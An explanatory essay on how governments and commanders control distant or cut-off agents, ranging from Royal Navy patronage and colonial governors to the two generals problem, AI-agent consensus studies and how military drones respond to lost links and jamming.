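Courts martial dealt with the cases that patronage did not. According to a 1929 article from the U.S. Naval Institute, they followed nearly every important British battle until Nelson's time, and after a victory one or more captains would have to explain faults that now look trivial. From 1749 the law prescribed death for an officer who, through cowardice, negligence or disaffection, failed to do his utmost against the enemy.

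These rules could conflict. At Toulon in 1744, Admiral Thomas Mathews attacked before his fleet had formed its line, and a court martial dismissed him from the service. John Byng sat on that court. In 1756, while sailing to relieve the British garrison on Minorca, Byng took care to keep his line in order and let a French fleet get away. The garrison surrendered, a court martial found that he had not done his utmost, and a firing squad shot him on a warship's deck in March 1757. Massie, in *The Spectator*, quotes the naval historian N.A.M. Rodger's judgement that the execution "sharply reversed the effects of the battle of Toulon" on officers.

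Allen cites casualties in single-ship actions during the Seven Years' War of 1756 to 1763 as evidence that the system worked. They ran about seven to one in Britain's favour, and Trafalgar was similarly lopsided. He also compares the navy with privateers, private ships licensed to take enemy merchantmen, which did without most of these rules because their owners wanted them to avoid warships. The army let officers buy their commissions, and Allen argues that it could do this because generals on land could see more of what their officers did. When ships got steam engines and captains could no longer blame the wind, the navy gave up much of the old system.

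### Did the rules win the battles?

In *Rum, Sodomy and the Nash* (2005), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, the political scientist Henry Farrell accused Allen of explaining institutions by their usefulness. Admirals took a third of the prize money their captains won, pursers had customary ways of skimming from supplies, and dockyard officials expected payment for prompt repairs. Farrell thought it more likely that powerful people had bargained for these customs, whatever the effect on the fleet, though an ingenious economist could find a benefit to the navy in each.

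Allen replied in the post's comments that he had tested his theory, and pointed to the privateers, the army and the disappearance of the rules in the nineteenth century. Farrell answered that usefulness was part of the explanation, but that politically powerful men probably got their favourites promoted whether or not it helped the navy.

Economists have since debated Allen's method. In *The Institutional Revolution*, a review of the book in which Allen extended his argument to the whole British state, Langlois (2013) defends him against the charge of telling "just-so" stories. Langlois argues that only a better explanation can defeat a weak one, and he proposes that the growth of markets did more to change institutions than any improvement in measuring people's work. He also mentions a simpler account of why the navy had stricter rules than the army: rich, poorly defended merchant ships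 tempted captains more than anything on land tempted colonels.

McCloskey (2013), in *A Neo-Institutionalism of Measurement, Without Measurement*, complains that Allen shows how each incentive could have worked but never how large its effect was. Many different models can explain the same victory. Benjamin and Tifrea (2007), in *Learning by Dying*, offer the rival explanation that British commanders got better with practice. Between 1660 and 1815, captains' death rate in combat fell by 98%, even as the navy won more. Benjamin and Tifrea credit long wartime experience and the prize system, so their account competes more with Allen's rules than with his incentives.

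Economists have measured patronage better than any other part of the system. Voth and Xu (2019), in *Patronage for Productivity*, traced the careers of 5,848 officers from 1690 to 1849 and looked for family ties between them and the navy's two most senior leaders. Those leaders changed every few years, so the same officer could be well connected in one year and not the next. The relatives whom admirals promoted did better than other captains, though they should have done worse if the admirals had simply been favouring family. According to their summary for VoxEU, a typical captain took or destroyed 0.8 enemy ships a year, and a connected one 1.3.

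Better postings do not seem to explain the difference, since connected captains also won more often when single ships met by chance. They did so mainly because fewer of their fights ended without a result. The most likely explanation for their success is that admirals knew which of their relatives could fight. But relatives promoted by the more biased Admiralty boards did worse, as Farrell would have expected. Voth and Xu have no comparable data for other navies, so they cannot say whether patronage helped Britain beat France.

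Punishment also had a measurable effect. *Encouraging Others*, by the same two economists, uses 963 courts martial and finds that captains related to a convicted officer fought much better afterwards, as Byng's relatives did after his execution. Officers with other powerful connections hardly improved, which suggests that it was the loss of their protector that frightened Byng's relatives.

### Governors who obeyed but did not comply

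It is much harder to tell from a distance whether a governor has ruled well than to count the ships a navy has captured. An official in Spanish America might wait a year or more for an answer from the king. If a royal order seemed unjust or unworkable, he could hold the document over his head as a sign of respect and declare "I obey but do not comply." In doing so, he acknowledged the king's right to command but assumed that the king would not have given the order had he known the facts. The official then suspended the order and wrote home to explain why.

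In 1542 Charles V issued the New Laws, which would have gradually ended the *encomienda*, a grant that entitled a colonist to tribute and labour from indigenous people. In Mexico, Viceroy Antonio de Mendoza and a royal inspector suspended the most contested parts while the colonists appealed. In Peru, Viceroy Blasco Núñez Vela insisted on enforcing the laws, and the colonists rebelled and killed him in battle in January 1546. By then the king had given way and let heirs inherit the grants.

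The historian John Leddy Phelan argued in 1960 that this flexibility helped to hold the empire together. It did so partly at the expense of the indigenous labourers whom the laws would have protected, who mostly could not threaten a viceroy as the colonists could. The formula still left the king more control than Monroe had over Jackson, because an official who openly suspended an order could carry it out later, while Jackson's capture of a city had already changed what his government could do next.

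Spain also reviewed its officials' conduct at the end of their terms. A judge held a *residencia*, a public inquiry at which anyone could bring a complaint, and a governor could not normally take up another post until the inquiry was over.

Other governments handed distant territories to chartered companies, which had a trade monopoly and the right to raise troops. The English East India Company paid low salaries but let its employees trade within Asia on their own account. The economic historian Santhi Hejeebu argued in 2005 that this kept them fairly honest, because an employee who was dismissed also lost his private trade. Emily Erikson and Peter Bearman (2006) studied more than 4,500 of the company's voyages and found that captains who left their routes against orders to trade for themselves had linked ports into a network that the company later profited from.

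Private gain was a poorer guide once the company ruled millions of people. In 1784 Parliament declared schemes of conquest in India "repugnant to the wish, the honour, and policy" of the nation, and barred the governor-general from starting a war without approval from London unless an attack was under way or in preparation. The exception was wide because the people using it were six months from London and also wrote the reports on whether an attack had been coming. Anderson's list includes six unauthorised British conquests in India and Burma between 1818 and 1852.

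One was Sind, now part of Pakistan, in 1843. The governor-general, Lord Ellenborough, told Queen Victoria that Britain had to remain supreme in India to exist there at all, and that the least sign of weakness would unite everyone against it. The company's directors recalled him the following year, partly over Sind, but Britain kept the territory.

### What the telegraph changed

Anderson notes that when a Russian explorer annexed the Amur region on his own initiative in 1850, a reply from St Petersburg took at least five months. Once cables had reached most colonies a few decades later, a minister could get an answer within a day or so. The British colonial secretary Michael Hicks Beach had no cable to southern Africa in 1878, when his high commissioner there, Bartle Frere, was moving towards war with the Zulus. "I cannot really control him without a telegraph," he wrote, adding that he did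 not know whether he could with one.

He had good reason to doubt it. In terms of the break-even delay, a telegraph cuts the age of the centre's news but does not narrow the preference gap. The agent also still chooses what to report. Russian officers in Central Asia could nearly always win an argument with St Petersburg because its only information came from them. And an officer can ignore a telegram. In September 1931 the Japanese cabinet, which was in touch with its army in Manchuria, decided against widening the fighting there, but the army's officers carried on until they had conquered the whole region.

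Faster messages did not by themselves improve everyday administration either. In an earlier study, which Voth and Xu cite, Xu examined British colonial governors from 1854 to 1966. Those with ties to the minister in London got better-paid colonies, but then raised less revenue and invested less. The difference disappeared only after Britain abolished patronage appointments in 1930, decades after cables had reached most of its empire. In the navy, patronage had favoured better officers, probably because a captain's results were easy to see, while a governor could find other explanations for low tax revenue.

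The telegraph also let people in the capital decide things they knew little about. During the Crimean War, on 3 May 1855, a French and British force sailed to capture Kerch, a port that supplied the Russian army. Within hours the French commander, François Canrobert, called his ships back because Napoleon III had telegraphed from Paris that he wanted them to fetch reinforcements instead. Canrobert gave up his command later that month. His successor, Aimable Pélissier, ignored many of the emperor's telegrams and sent the expedition out again, and it took Kerch on 24 May with hardly any losses. But Pélissier also misjudged things, and his assault on Sevastopol in June failed with thousands of casualties.

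In civil government, the capital's own interests could be the problem. In 1875 Lord Northbrook, the viceroy of India, passed a tariff law that kept a duty on imported cotton cloth because he needed the revenue for his budget. Lord Salisbury, the minister responsible for India, was under pressure from Lancashire cotton mills and rebuked him for not first consulting London by telegraph. Northbrook soon resigned. Salisbury's control had improved, but it is hard to argue that India was better governed as a result.

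### Settlements on Mars and beyond

A government on Earth could get an answer from Mars within 44 minutes, far sooner than Monroe could get one from Florida. But a flight takes six to nine months with present rockets, and the planets are well placed for one only about every 26 months. As in Le Guin's novels, messages would travel much faster than people. A minister could recall a disobedient governor by radio, but the governor's replacement might not arrive for two years or more.

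Current law puts space settlers under governments on Earth. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from claiming territory in space, but it makes each state responsible for what its citizens and companies do there and requires it to supervise them. SpaceX's 2020 terms of service for Starlink called Mars a "free planet" over which no government on Earth has authority, but a company's contract with its customers cannot release a state from a treaty.

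The astrobiologist Jacob Haqq-Misra argues in *Sovereign Mars* (2022) that settlers should be independent from the start. They would give up their citizenship on Earth, and nobody on Earth could own land on Mars or interfere in its politics. He hopes they would then develop new ways of living instead of copying old ones. Kelly and Zach Weinersmith, in *A City on Mars* (2023), think a settlement would probably depend on Earth for a very long time, and would prefer to have international rules in place before anyone tries to build one.

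Dependence on supplies would give Earth a hold over settlers that Spain never had over its colonists, who could grow their own food. But a government that withholds spare parts for an oxygen plant threatens everyone in the settlement, including those who obeyed, so it could not easily use the threat to settle a dispute over taxes.

Independence also has dangers. The astrobiologist Charles Cockell has long argued that space settlements would be unusually prone to tyranny, because whoever controls the air supply can kill dissenters by shutting it off. He proposes dividing control of such systems among many people. In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney concludes that humanity should not found space settlements, because he expects them to break away from Earth and perhaps threaten it by diverting asteroids.

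There is a little evidence on how loyalties might shift. Natalia Supolkina and colleagues (2021) studied two crews of six who lived in sealed modules in Moscow, one for 17 days and the other for four months, with delayed communication for part of the time. Over time, the crews shared fewer of their needs and problems with mission control and grew closer to one another. The crews were small groups of volunteers who knew they would soon go home, so settlers with children born on Mars might grow much more distant from Earth.

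Radio would be far less help to a government trying to rule a settlement around another star. Even the nearest such star is more than four light years away, so a reply would take over eight years to arrive. The philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2018 that no central authority could keep the peace across such distances, so spreading through the galaxy would probably lead to catastrophic wars. The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied in 2019 that Torres had too readily projected today's conflicts onto the distant future, and that staying on one planet was the greater risk.

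Advanced AI might help settlers avoid the delay. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that such systems could preserve an institution's goals almost indefinitely, because exact copies could settle disputes about what its founders meant. A ship could carry a copy, so that settlers could consult their government's judgement without waiting eight years for it. The copy would not know what people on Earth had learned or decided since they sent the last message the ship received, and the settlers would have to be willing to obey it.

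## What separated units cannot agree on, and what happens when contact returns

A captain who has lost contact with headquarters can still decide for herself, but when two captains who have lost contact with each other have to act together, each needs to know what the other will do.

### The two generals

In 1978, the computer scientist Jim Gray described a problem in which two divisions of an army are camped on opposite sides of a valley, with the enemy between them. If both attack at dawn, they will win, but if only one does, the enemy will destroy it. Neither general will attack unless he is certain that the other will too. They can communicate only by a messenger, who may get caught crossing the valley.

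General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. A does not know that it arrived, so he will not attack yet. B understands this and sends the messenger back with a confirmation, which also arrives. But B does not know whether it got through, and he knows that A will not attack without it. However many times the messenger crosses safely, the general who sent him last does not know whether his message arrived.

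Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, give a short proof that no exchange of messages can solve the problem. Suppose some plan guaranteed a joint attack after ten messages. The general who sent the tenth attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so he would also attack if it had been lost. Because the plan guarantees a joint attack, the other general would then attack too, even without the tenth message. Nine messages would therefore have been enough. The same argument removes each earlier message in turn until none is left. But without any messages, B would never have heard of the attack, so no such plan exists.

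The proof does not depend on how dangerous the valley is. A one-in-a-million chance of losing the messenger is enough to rule out certainty.

### Common knowledge

A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses show that the generals need common knowledge of the attack, and that each message adds at most one level. After the first message, B knows the plan. After the reply, A knows that B knows. After the third, B knows that A knows that B knows. No finite number of messages can give them common knowledge.

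An old puzzle shows why it matters what each party knows about the other's knowledge. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's mud but not their own. Their father tells them together that at least one of them is muddy, which both already knew. He asks whether either can prove that they are muddy, and both say no. When he asks again, both say yes. Alice has worked out that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and answered yes the first time. If the father had told each child separately, neither could have worked it out, because neither would know what the other had heard.

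A public announcement can create common knowledge, which separate messages cannot, but only if all the listeners know that the others are listening. A radio broadcast through jamming does not meet that condition. According to *Common knowledge revisited*, Halpern and Moses proved that when delivery is not guaranteed, messages cannot create any common knowledge that would not have arisen without them. Cut-off units can still rely on what they all learned beforehand, as drivers rely on one another to know what a red light means.

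*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that a long run of confirmations can be no better than silence, even though it seems close to common knowledge. Suppose the enemy has a 49% chance of being weak tonight, and only general A can see whether it is. If the enemy is weak, each general gains 2 from a joint attack. A general who attacks alone or attacks a strong enemy loses 4, and one who stays in camp gains and loses nothing. When the enemy is weak, A's radio sends B a message, and the two radios then automatically confirm each other's messages until one gets lost. Each message has a 20% chance of getting lost.

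This argument follows the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*. If general B has heard nothing, the enemy is probably strong, so he stays in camp. Suppose A has sent a message and received no confirmation. Either his message got lost (a chance of 0.2) or B's confirmation did (0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16), so the chance that B heard nothing is 0.2 / 0.36, or five in nine. Even if B would attack after hearing the message, A can expect to lose 4/3 by attacking, so he stays in camp as well. B then faces the same odds if he has sent one confirmation and heard nothing more. The same reasoning applies after any number of messages, so neither general ever attacks.

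Rubinstein himself found it hard to imagine a real player holding back after, say, 17 messages. The result also depends on how much harm a lone attack would do. At these rates of message loss, the generals could sensibly agree to attack after the first message if the harm from attacking alone were less than 80% of the gain from a joint attack.

The confirmations themselves prevent the attack. If A sends one message that needs no reply and B attacks whenever he receives it, B has an 80% chance of joining A's attack. A's average gain from attacking is then 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 4, or 0.8.

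### Accepting a small risk

Real armies similarly give up on certainty and try to make failure unlikely. If A sends five copies of his message by routes that fail independently, each with a 20% chance of loss, the chance of losing all five is 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000. With ten copies it is about 1 in 10 million, and no number of copies brings it to zero.

The calculation depends heavily on the routes failing independently. If there is also a 1% chance that a jammer blocks every copy, the risk is 1.03% with five copies and 1.00% with ten, so the extra copies achieve almost nothing. A flare or a rider on another road would help more than five more radio messages.

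Confirmations are still useful because they determine who bears the remaining risk. If A waits for B's confirmation before attacking, A will never attack alone, but B may, since B cannot tell whether the confirmation arrived. The last message should therefore come from the division more likely to survive attacking alone.

Many joint operations do not need perfect timing. Halpern and Moses describe weaker kinds of shared knowledge that let units act within a fixed time of each other, and many practical systems can achieve this knowledge.

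### When a fleet splits in two

A partition is a split of a network into groups that cannot exchange messages. Suppose jamming cuts a fleet of five ships into a group of three and a group of two. The fleet has one tanker with enough fuel for one more ship, and both groups' records show that it is free. The group of three assigns it to one of its ships. A captain in the other group then asks whether she can have it. Her group can say yes, which conflicts with the first decision, or it can refuse to answer until contact returns. It cannot do better, because it cannot tell whether the other group has already assigned the tanker.

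This is an example of the CAP theorem, which the computer scientist Eric Brewer conjectured and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved in 2002. Lynch (2025) explains in *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems* that a web service cannot in general guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance at once. Consistency means that everyone sees the same up-to-date record, and availability means that every request gets an answer. A fleet cannot choose whether an enemy jams it, so it has to choose between consistency and availability for as long as the partition lasts.

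A divided force can wait for contact before making some decisions and make others without it. *Complete CALM* (2026) treats Gilbert and Lynch's result as a special case of a general test for which decisions need coordination. Roughly, a group can safely announce a conclusion if nothing the other group might know could overturn it. It can safely report "There is a mine here", because further reports only add to the chart, but not "The tanker is free", because the other group may already have claimed the tanker.

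The fleet can also divide a shared limit in advance. If a government allows the fleet to fire 50 long-range missiles and each captain receives a quota of ten, the ships cannot exceed the limit however they split up. But the group of two must stop at 20, even if the other three ships have fired none.

For decisions that cannot be divided, many computer systems use a majority rule. A group may decide for the whole fleet only if it contains more than half of all the ships, which means at least three in this fleet of five. The group of three can therefore carry on, while the group of two can make only local decisions. Two separate groups can never both have three ships. Any two groups of three also share at least one ship, so a later majority will always include a ship that has a record of the earlier decision.

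The ships have to count a majority out of all five, not just the ships they can hear, or both groups would think they had a majority. But if the enemy sinks three ships, the two survivors can never again decide for the fleet, because they cannot tell sunk ships from silent ones. If the fleet splits into groups of two, two and one, no group has a majority.

The admiral may also be in the smaller group and go on giving orders after the other three ships have chosen a replacement. A *lease* prevents this by ending her authority over the fleet, say, an hour after she last heard from at least two other ships. The group of three waits slightly longer than that before choosing a new admiral, and nobody commands the whole fleet during the wait.

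Majority rules depend on everyone reporting honestly. If the enemy has captured a ship with its codes, the enemy can use it to tell different captains different things. Computer scientists call this the *Byzantine generals problem*. In its basic form, a group needs at least 3*B* + 1 members to reach agreement despite *B* traitors. Five ships can therefore cope with one traitor, but the group of three cannot cope with any unless its messages carry signatures that nobody can forge.

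### Can AI agents agree?

Groups of AI agents sometimes fail to agree even when every message arrives. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a number and asked groups of four, eight or sixteen to settle on one of those numbers. No agent had any reason to prefer its own. Only 41.6% of the 600 runs without saboteurs reached a valid agreement within 50 rounds, and most of the failed groups ran out of time. Success fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. Merely warning the agents that there might be saboteurs lowered the better model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

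These were small models, far weaker than the best current ones. The larger one succeeded 67.4% of the time and the smaller one 15.8%, so size clearly matters. But a few lines of ordinary code that made every agent take the lowest number would have succeeded every time. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) similarly finds that agents can fail to agree even when the group has few enough traitors that a known algorithm would guarantee success. It seems safer to use such an algorithm to count the votes and use the models only to judge the options.

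In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) damaged messages in more than 29,000 runs of AI teams doing tasks such as online shopping and software repair. In two of the three team layouts, evidence reached the final decision-maker by a single route. In the third, the agent that gathered the evidence also sent it directly to the decision-maker. When messages were missing, late, out of date or incomplete, teams with the second route succeeded 53% of the time, compared with about 3% for teams with a single route.

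The gap is partly due to the design of the test, which put most of the faults on a step that the second route bypassed. When the original request was lost instead, the second route hardly helped, because nobody had gathered any evidence to send. Some runs also counted as failures even though the final answer was right, because the evidence for it was missing. Still, with the same faults, changing the layout rescued 19% to 27% of failed runs, while switching models rescued less than 5%.

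Failures were more likely to go unnoticed at first when a message arrived incomplete than when it never arrived. Zhou and colleagues found that 20.7% of failures gave no immediate warning. The share was 76.2% when a message arrived with some of its content missing, and zero when evidence missed its deadline or never came. A team waiting for a report notices if it doesn't arrive, but may not notice that three lines are missing from one that does.

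### Why joint plans are hard to compute

Headquarters could try to avoid the need for messages by planning what each ship should do in every case, but the number of cases grows extremely fast. Suppose two ships each look out once an hour, see either an enemy or nothing, and then advance or hold. Over four hours, one ship can see 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 sequences, counting incomplete ones. A full plan gives an action for each, so there are 2³⁰, or about a billion, possible plans for one ship and about a billion billion for the pair.

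A planner with only one ship does not have to search through every possibility, because it can reduce everything the ship has seen to one estimate of where the enemy is and choose the best action from there. This shortcut fails with two ships, because the best action for one depends on what the other will do, and that depends on things the first cannot see.

In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013, first presented in 2000), Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proved how much harder control becomes when decision-makers cannot share what they see. They imagine two players who each see one randomly chosen square of an enormous grid and must pick a tile for it. The players lose if their squares are neighbours and the tiles clash. Because neither sees the other's square, they can be sure of success only if they have worked out a valid pattern for the whole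 grid in advance.

A single decision-maker who can see everything can find the best plan in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. Bernstein and colleagues proved that no method can do this for two or more decision-makers with separate information. In the worst case, the time needed most likely grows doubly exponentially, meaning the exponent itself grows exponentially, so faster computers barely help. But the proof is about finding the best plan in the hardest cases, and a commander usually needs only a decent plan for an ordinary case. She can also make the problem easier by giving the ships tasks that seldom depend on each other.

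### Substitutes for messages

The simplest arrangement is a time and place to meet. *MoRoCo* (2025) tested two teams of two robots with short-range radios in an office of 100 by 30 metres. The teams had to make contact within 1,800 seconds and did so after 1,565. They explored only 8.6% of the area twice.

Meetings take time away from the task, and the agreed place may turn out to be a bad one. Rossano, Lim and How (2026), in *Communication-Constrained Multi-Robot Exploration With Adaptive Communication Windows*, simulated three robots mapping mazes, tunnels and city streets. Robots that always met as scheduled usually shared more of their information, but the team discovered less because they kept travelling back over ground already covered. Robots that met only by chance sometimes duplicated each other's exploration.

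A third method let robots skip scheduled meetings if the detour was too long, but made a meeting compulsory after many missed ones. It cut exploration time by up to 23% compared with the alternatives. Its average advantage over chance meetings was smaller, between 1.9% and 10.3%, and was greatest on maps where robots were unlikely to run into each other. The simulated robots always knew exactly where they were, but real robots in a tunnel may not. Robots also waste time when they arrive early, so *BodyGuards* (2026) lets them revise their routes to use the time before a meeting.

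Zones let units work without contact. If one ship takes the eastern half of a bay and another the western half, they will neither search the same water nor shoot at each other. But if two raiders arrive and each pick a half at random, both will be in the same zone half the time, and one ship will have to face them alone while the other waits idle nearby.

People who have not agreed on a plan can sometimes coordinate by choosing whatever stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices *focal points*. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he described asking people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York without talking first. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. His respondents lived in Connecticut and often arrived by train, so visitors from elsewhere might have chosen differently. If two patrols that have lost contact rely on a focal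 point to meet, an enemy who knows the area can also guess where they will go.

Units that lose contact can rely on default roles to decide who does what. If two ships lose each other in fog and both wait, they will never meet, and if both search, they may keep missing each other. If the junior captain always waits and the senior captain always searches, they will probably meet eventually. This rule works poorly when the junior captain has the better radar, or when the enemy has sunk her ship and the senior captain keeps searching.

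Machines can also avoid each other by following a local rule. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss* (2026) simulated 40 to 100 warehouse robots with a 20% chance of communication loss. The robots' software predicted the missing information, and a safety filter overrode any movement that looked dangerous. No robots collided, and the filter changed fewer than 8% of their movements. Avoiding collisions is easier than attacking together, though, because a robot that lacks information can usually slow down.

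### Fighting on after peace

Britain and the United States signed a peace treaty at Ghent on 24 December 1814. On 8 January 1815, before news of the treaty reached Louisiana, a British army attacked New Orleans. The British lost about 2,000 men killed, wounded or missing, and Andrew Jackson's American force lost 71.

Slow news was only part of the reason for the attack. The treaty was to take effect when both governments had ratified it, which happened on 17 February, so the two countries were still legally at war. The British government had also told its commander, Edward Pakenham, to ignore reports of peace until he had official word of the American president's ratification. Even if news of the signing had reached Pakenham in time, he would probably have attacked.

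The diplomats at Ghent had planned for the delay. The treaty let each side keep ships captured during a grace period after ratification, which grew with distance from 12 days off most of the North American coast to 120 days in the most remote seas. Any ship captured after that had to be returned. On 30 June 1815, after the period had run out, the American warship *Peacock* met the *Nautilus*, a small British ship, between Java and Sumatra. The British commander called across that the war was over. The American captain suspected a trick, ordered him to lower his flag, and opened fire when he refused, killing several of the British crew. The Americans later gave the ship back.

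Jackson had been just as wary. He kept New Orleans under martial law until official news of peace arrived in March, although unofficial reports had reached the city weeks earlier. He arrested a state senator who criticised him for it, and then the federal judge who ordered the senator's release. The judge later fined him $1,000.

The Japanese lieutenant Hiroo Onoda held out for nearly 29 years after Japan surrendered. The army had sent him to the Philippine island of Lubang in December 1944 to fight as a guerrilla. From October 1945, he and his three companions found leaflets saying that the war was over. They studied the leaflets and decided they were forgeries, and later dismissed letters and photographs from their families as well. Over the years they killed about 30 islanders. Onoda, by then alone, gave up in March 1974, after his former commander flew to Lubang and read him an order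 to stop. He had orders to keep fighting but no agreed way to recognise a genuine order to stop, such as a secret code word, which might have saved most of those lives.

### Orders that arrive late, twice or from the enemy

If a unit's authority to fire expires at a set time, the unit can be stopped even when no message can reach it. Iranian media attributed the expected delay in April's ceasefire to units in underground bases with no telephone or internet connection, according to haqqin.az's *Моджтаба Хаменеи объявил о прекращении огня*. If those units' authority had lapsed every few hours unless headquarters renewed it, they would have stopped without being told. But an enemy could then have stopped them from firing during the war by jamming the renewals.

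When contact returns, old orders may arrive all at once and out of sequence. Suppose the convoy captain receives order 43, which tells her to wait outside the strait, and then order 42, which tells her to enter it. Because headquarters numbers its orders, she knows that 42 is out of date. If she has orders 41 and 43 but not 42, she can tell that one is missing and ask for it. Numbers also make it safe to send several copies of an order, because a captain who receives "fire two missiles" five times under the same number can tell that she should fire two missiles, not ten.

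The newest order may be based on old information. Headquarters can guard against this by stating its assumptions in the order, for example "turn back if you have not yet entered the strait". If the captain is already halfway through and turning round would be more dangerous than going on, she knows the order was not written for her situation.

She also needs to know that the order is genuine. In one common method, she and headquarters share a secret key. Headquarters calculates a short code from the key and the order's text, number and time, and sends the code with the order. The captain repeats the calculation and checks that her result matches. An enemy without the key cannot produce the right code for a forged recall. He can record a genuine recall and transmit it again a week later, but the captain can tell from its number and time that it is old. If he captures the ship, he also captures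 the key, so each ship should have a different one. With a digital signature, the captain needs only a public key, which lets her check orders but not forge them.

A strict check will sometimes reject a genuine recall, perhaps because interference has corrupted it or the captain has had to destroy her codes. Headquarters could require less proof for an order to stop than for an order to attack, since stopping by mistake usually does less harm, but that would make it easier for an enemy to call off an attack with a forged order. The choice is hardest for nuclear forces, because either mistake could be catastrophic.

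A split fleet also has to reconcile its groups' records of what they did. Some records are easy to merge. If the groups found different mines, the new chart can show them all. But if one group has swept a mine and deleted it from its chart, the mine will reappear when the charts are combined. Captains should therefore record the sweeping as a separate entry and never delete anything.

Ships can find conflicting decisions if each log entry lists the latest entry its author had seen from every other ship. Suppose one captain ordered a tanker south and another ordered it north. If the second captain had seen the first order, she was changing it. If neither had seen the other's entry, they decided independently, and someone has to resolve the conflict. The fleet might have a rule that the majority group's decision stands, which settles who gets the tanker if it still has its fuel. But if one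 group was shelling a neutral port while the other promised not to attack it, no rule can undo the damage, and the government will have to apologise or pay compensation.

A useful log records what the captain did, what she knew at the time, and which orders she had. Without this, an inquiry may blame her for breaking a truce she had not heard of, or excuse her for breaking one she had. Software can make tampering visible by adding to each entry a code calculated from the previous entry, so that an altered entry no longer matches the code in the next one. A captain who controls the whole log could still recalculate every code, so ships should exchange copies whenever they are in contact. However, more copies make it more likely that the enemy will capture one and learn how the fleet makes decisions.

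## What drones do when they lose their operator

A drone that loses contact with its operator follows whatever rule its programmers or crew chose before take-off. It can't reconsider its plan the way a ship's captain out of contact could if she found mines in the channel. An enemy who has captured a similar drone may also know the rule.

### From a missed signal to a response

Control messages normally reach a drone many times a second, and the autopilot tracks when the last one arrived. According to PX4's *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)*, part of the manual for a free autopilot program, the autopilot treats the link as lost once no message has arrived for a time set by the user. The drone then holds its position for a further period in case the signal returns. If it doesn't, the autopilot carries out the action the user has chosen, such as circling, returning home, landing or shutting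 off the motors. By default, though, it ignores the loss if the drone is flying a stored route.

The length of the first timer is a compromise, because a short timer makes the drone break off its task whenever a row of trees blocks the signal, while a long one may let it fly well past the point where its pilot wanted it to turn. At 20 metres a second, a drone covers 10 metres in half a second and 200 metres in ten seconds.

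The autopilot usually cannot determine why the signal stopped. *Radio Failsafe*, a page in the ArduPilot manual, lists several triggers, including the pilot switching off the transmitter, the drone flying out of range and a broken wire. The drone responds the same way to all of them, and a jammer can trigger that response too.

| Programmed response | When it works well | How an enemy can exploit it |
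|---|---|---|
| Hover or circle | The gap is short | Keep jamming until the battery runs out, or shoot at an easy target |
| Return home | The drone is worth saving | Turn it back whenever it approaches, or follow it to its crew |
| Land | The ground below is friendly | Collect the drone and the data on it |
| Shut off the motors | A runaway drone would be dangerous | Bring it down by jamming alone |
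| Continue the route | The target cannot move | Move the target, or wait along the route |
| Attack | A person has already chosen the target | Put out decoys |

In The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, a Ukrainian officer with the call sign "Secret" says that some Russian drones, when jammed, turn back towards the last place where they had a stable signal. They come forward again when the jamming stops. By switching the jammer on and off, his soldiers can keep a drone in one area until it runs out of fuel.

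Repeated jamming can send a drone back and forth only if the drone resumes its mission when the signal returns. In ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function*, the default response to a long loss of signal is to fly home, and the aircraft does not return to its earlier flight mode by itself when the signal comes back. That would stop the drone going back and forth, but a single long burst of jamming could then end the mission unless the pilot stepped in. A designer could instead make the drone continue its mission after its third loss of signal. But an enemy who learned of the rule could trigger it with three short bursts, and the drone would then ignore a genuine loss of signal that should have made it turn back.

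Jamming satellite navigation as well may leave a drone unable to determine its position and fly home. According to PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, when several failures trigger different actions, the autopilot takes the most severe one, so a drone that would have returned after one failure may land after two.

An enemy can also send false signals. Secret's unit impersonated Russian pilots and sent their drones a command to disconnect and reconnect. The drones disconnected, failed to reconnect and fell to the ground. In December 2011 Iran captured an American RQ-170 stealth drone almost intact. An Iranian engineer said that Iran had cut the drone's control link and fed it false satellite positions, so that it landed in Iran while its navigation system placed it at its base in Afghanistan. American officials blamed a malfunction, and nobody outside the two governments knows for certain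 which account is right.

### Cables, relays and meshes

The simplest way to defeat a radio jammer is to control the drone through a cable instead. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable that carries commands to the drone and clear video back to the operator. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that such drones rose from about 20% to 70% of those that Ukraine's National Guard uses.

The cable takes up weight that could have gone to explosives or batteries, and it limits how far the drone can fly. It can also snag on trees or snap in a sharp turn, and an enemy can sometimes follow it back to the crew. The drone still needs a rule for what to do if the cable breaks.

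Crews who need more range can use radio links that are harder to jam. The Ghost Dragon, a reconnaissance drone made by the Estonian company KrattWorks, constantly scans for unjammed frequencies and hops between them, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*. But hopping doesn't work if a jammer covers every band the radio can use.

Operators can also put a relay in the air between themselves and the drone. In the earlier example, the jamming was 250 times as strong as the signal from an operator 5 kilometres away. A relay with the same power 1 kilometre from the drone would cut that to 10 times. It could also reach drones behind hills that block the operator's signal. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* cautions that relays are not always available or reliable in battle. If a crew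 has only one relay, the enemy can shoot it down and cut off every drone that depends on it.

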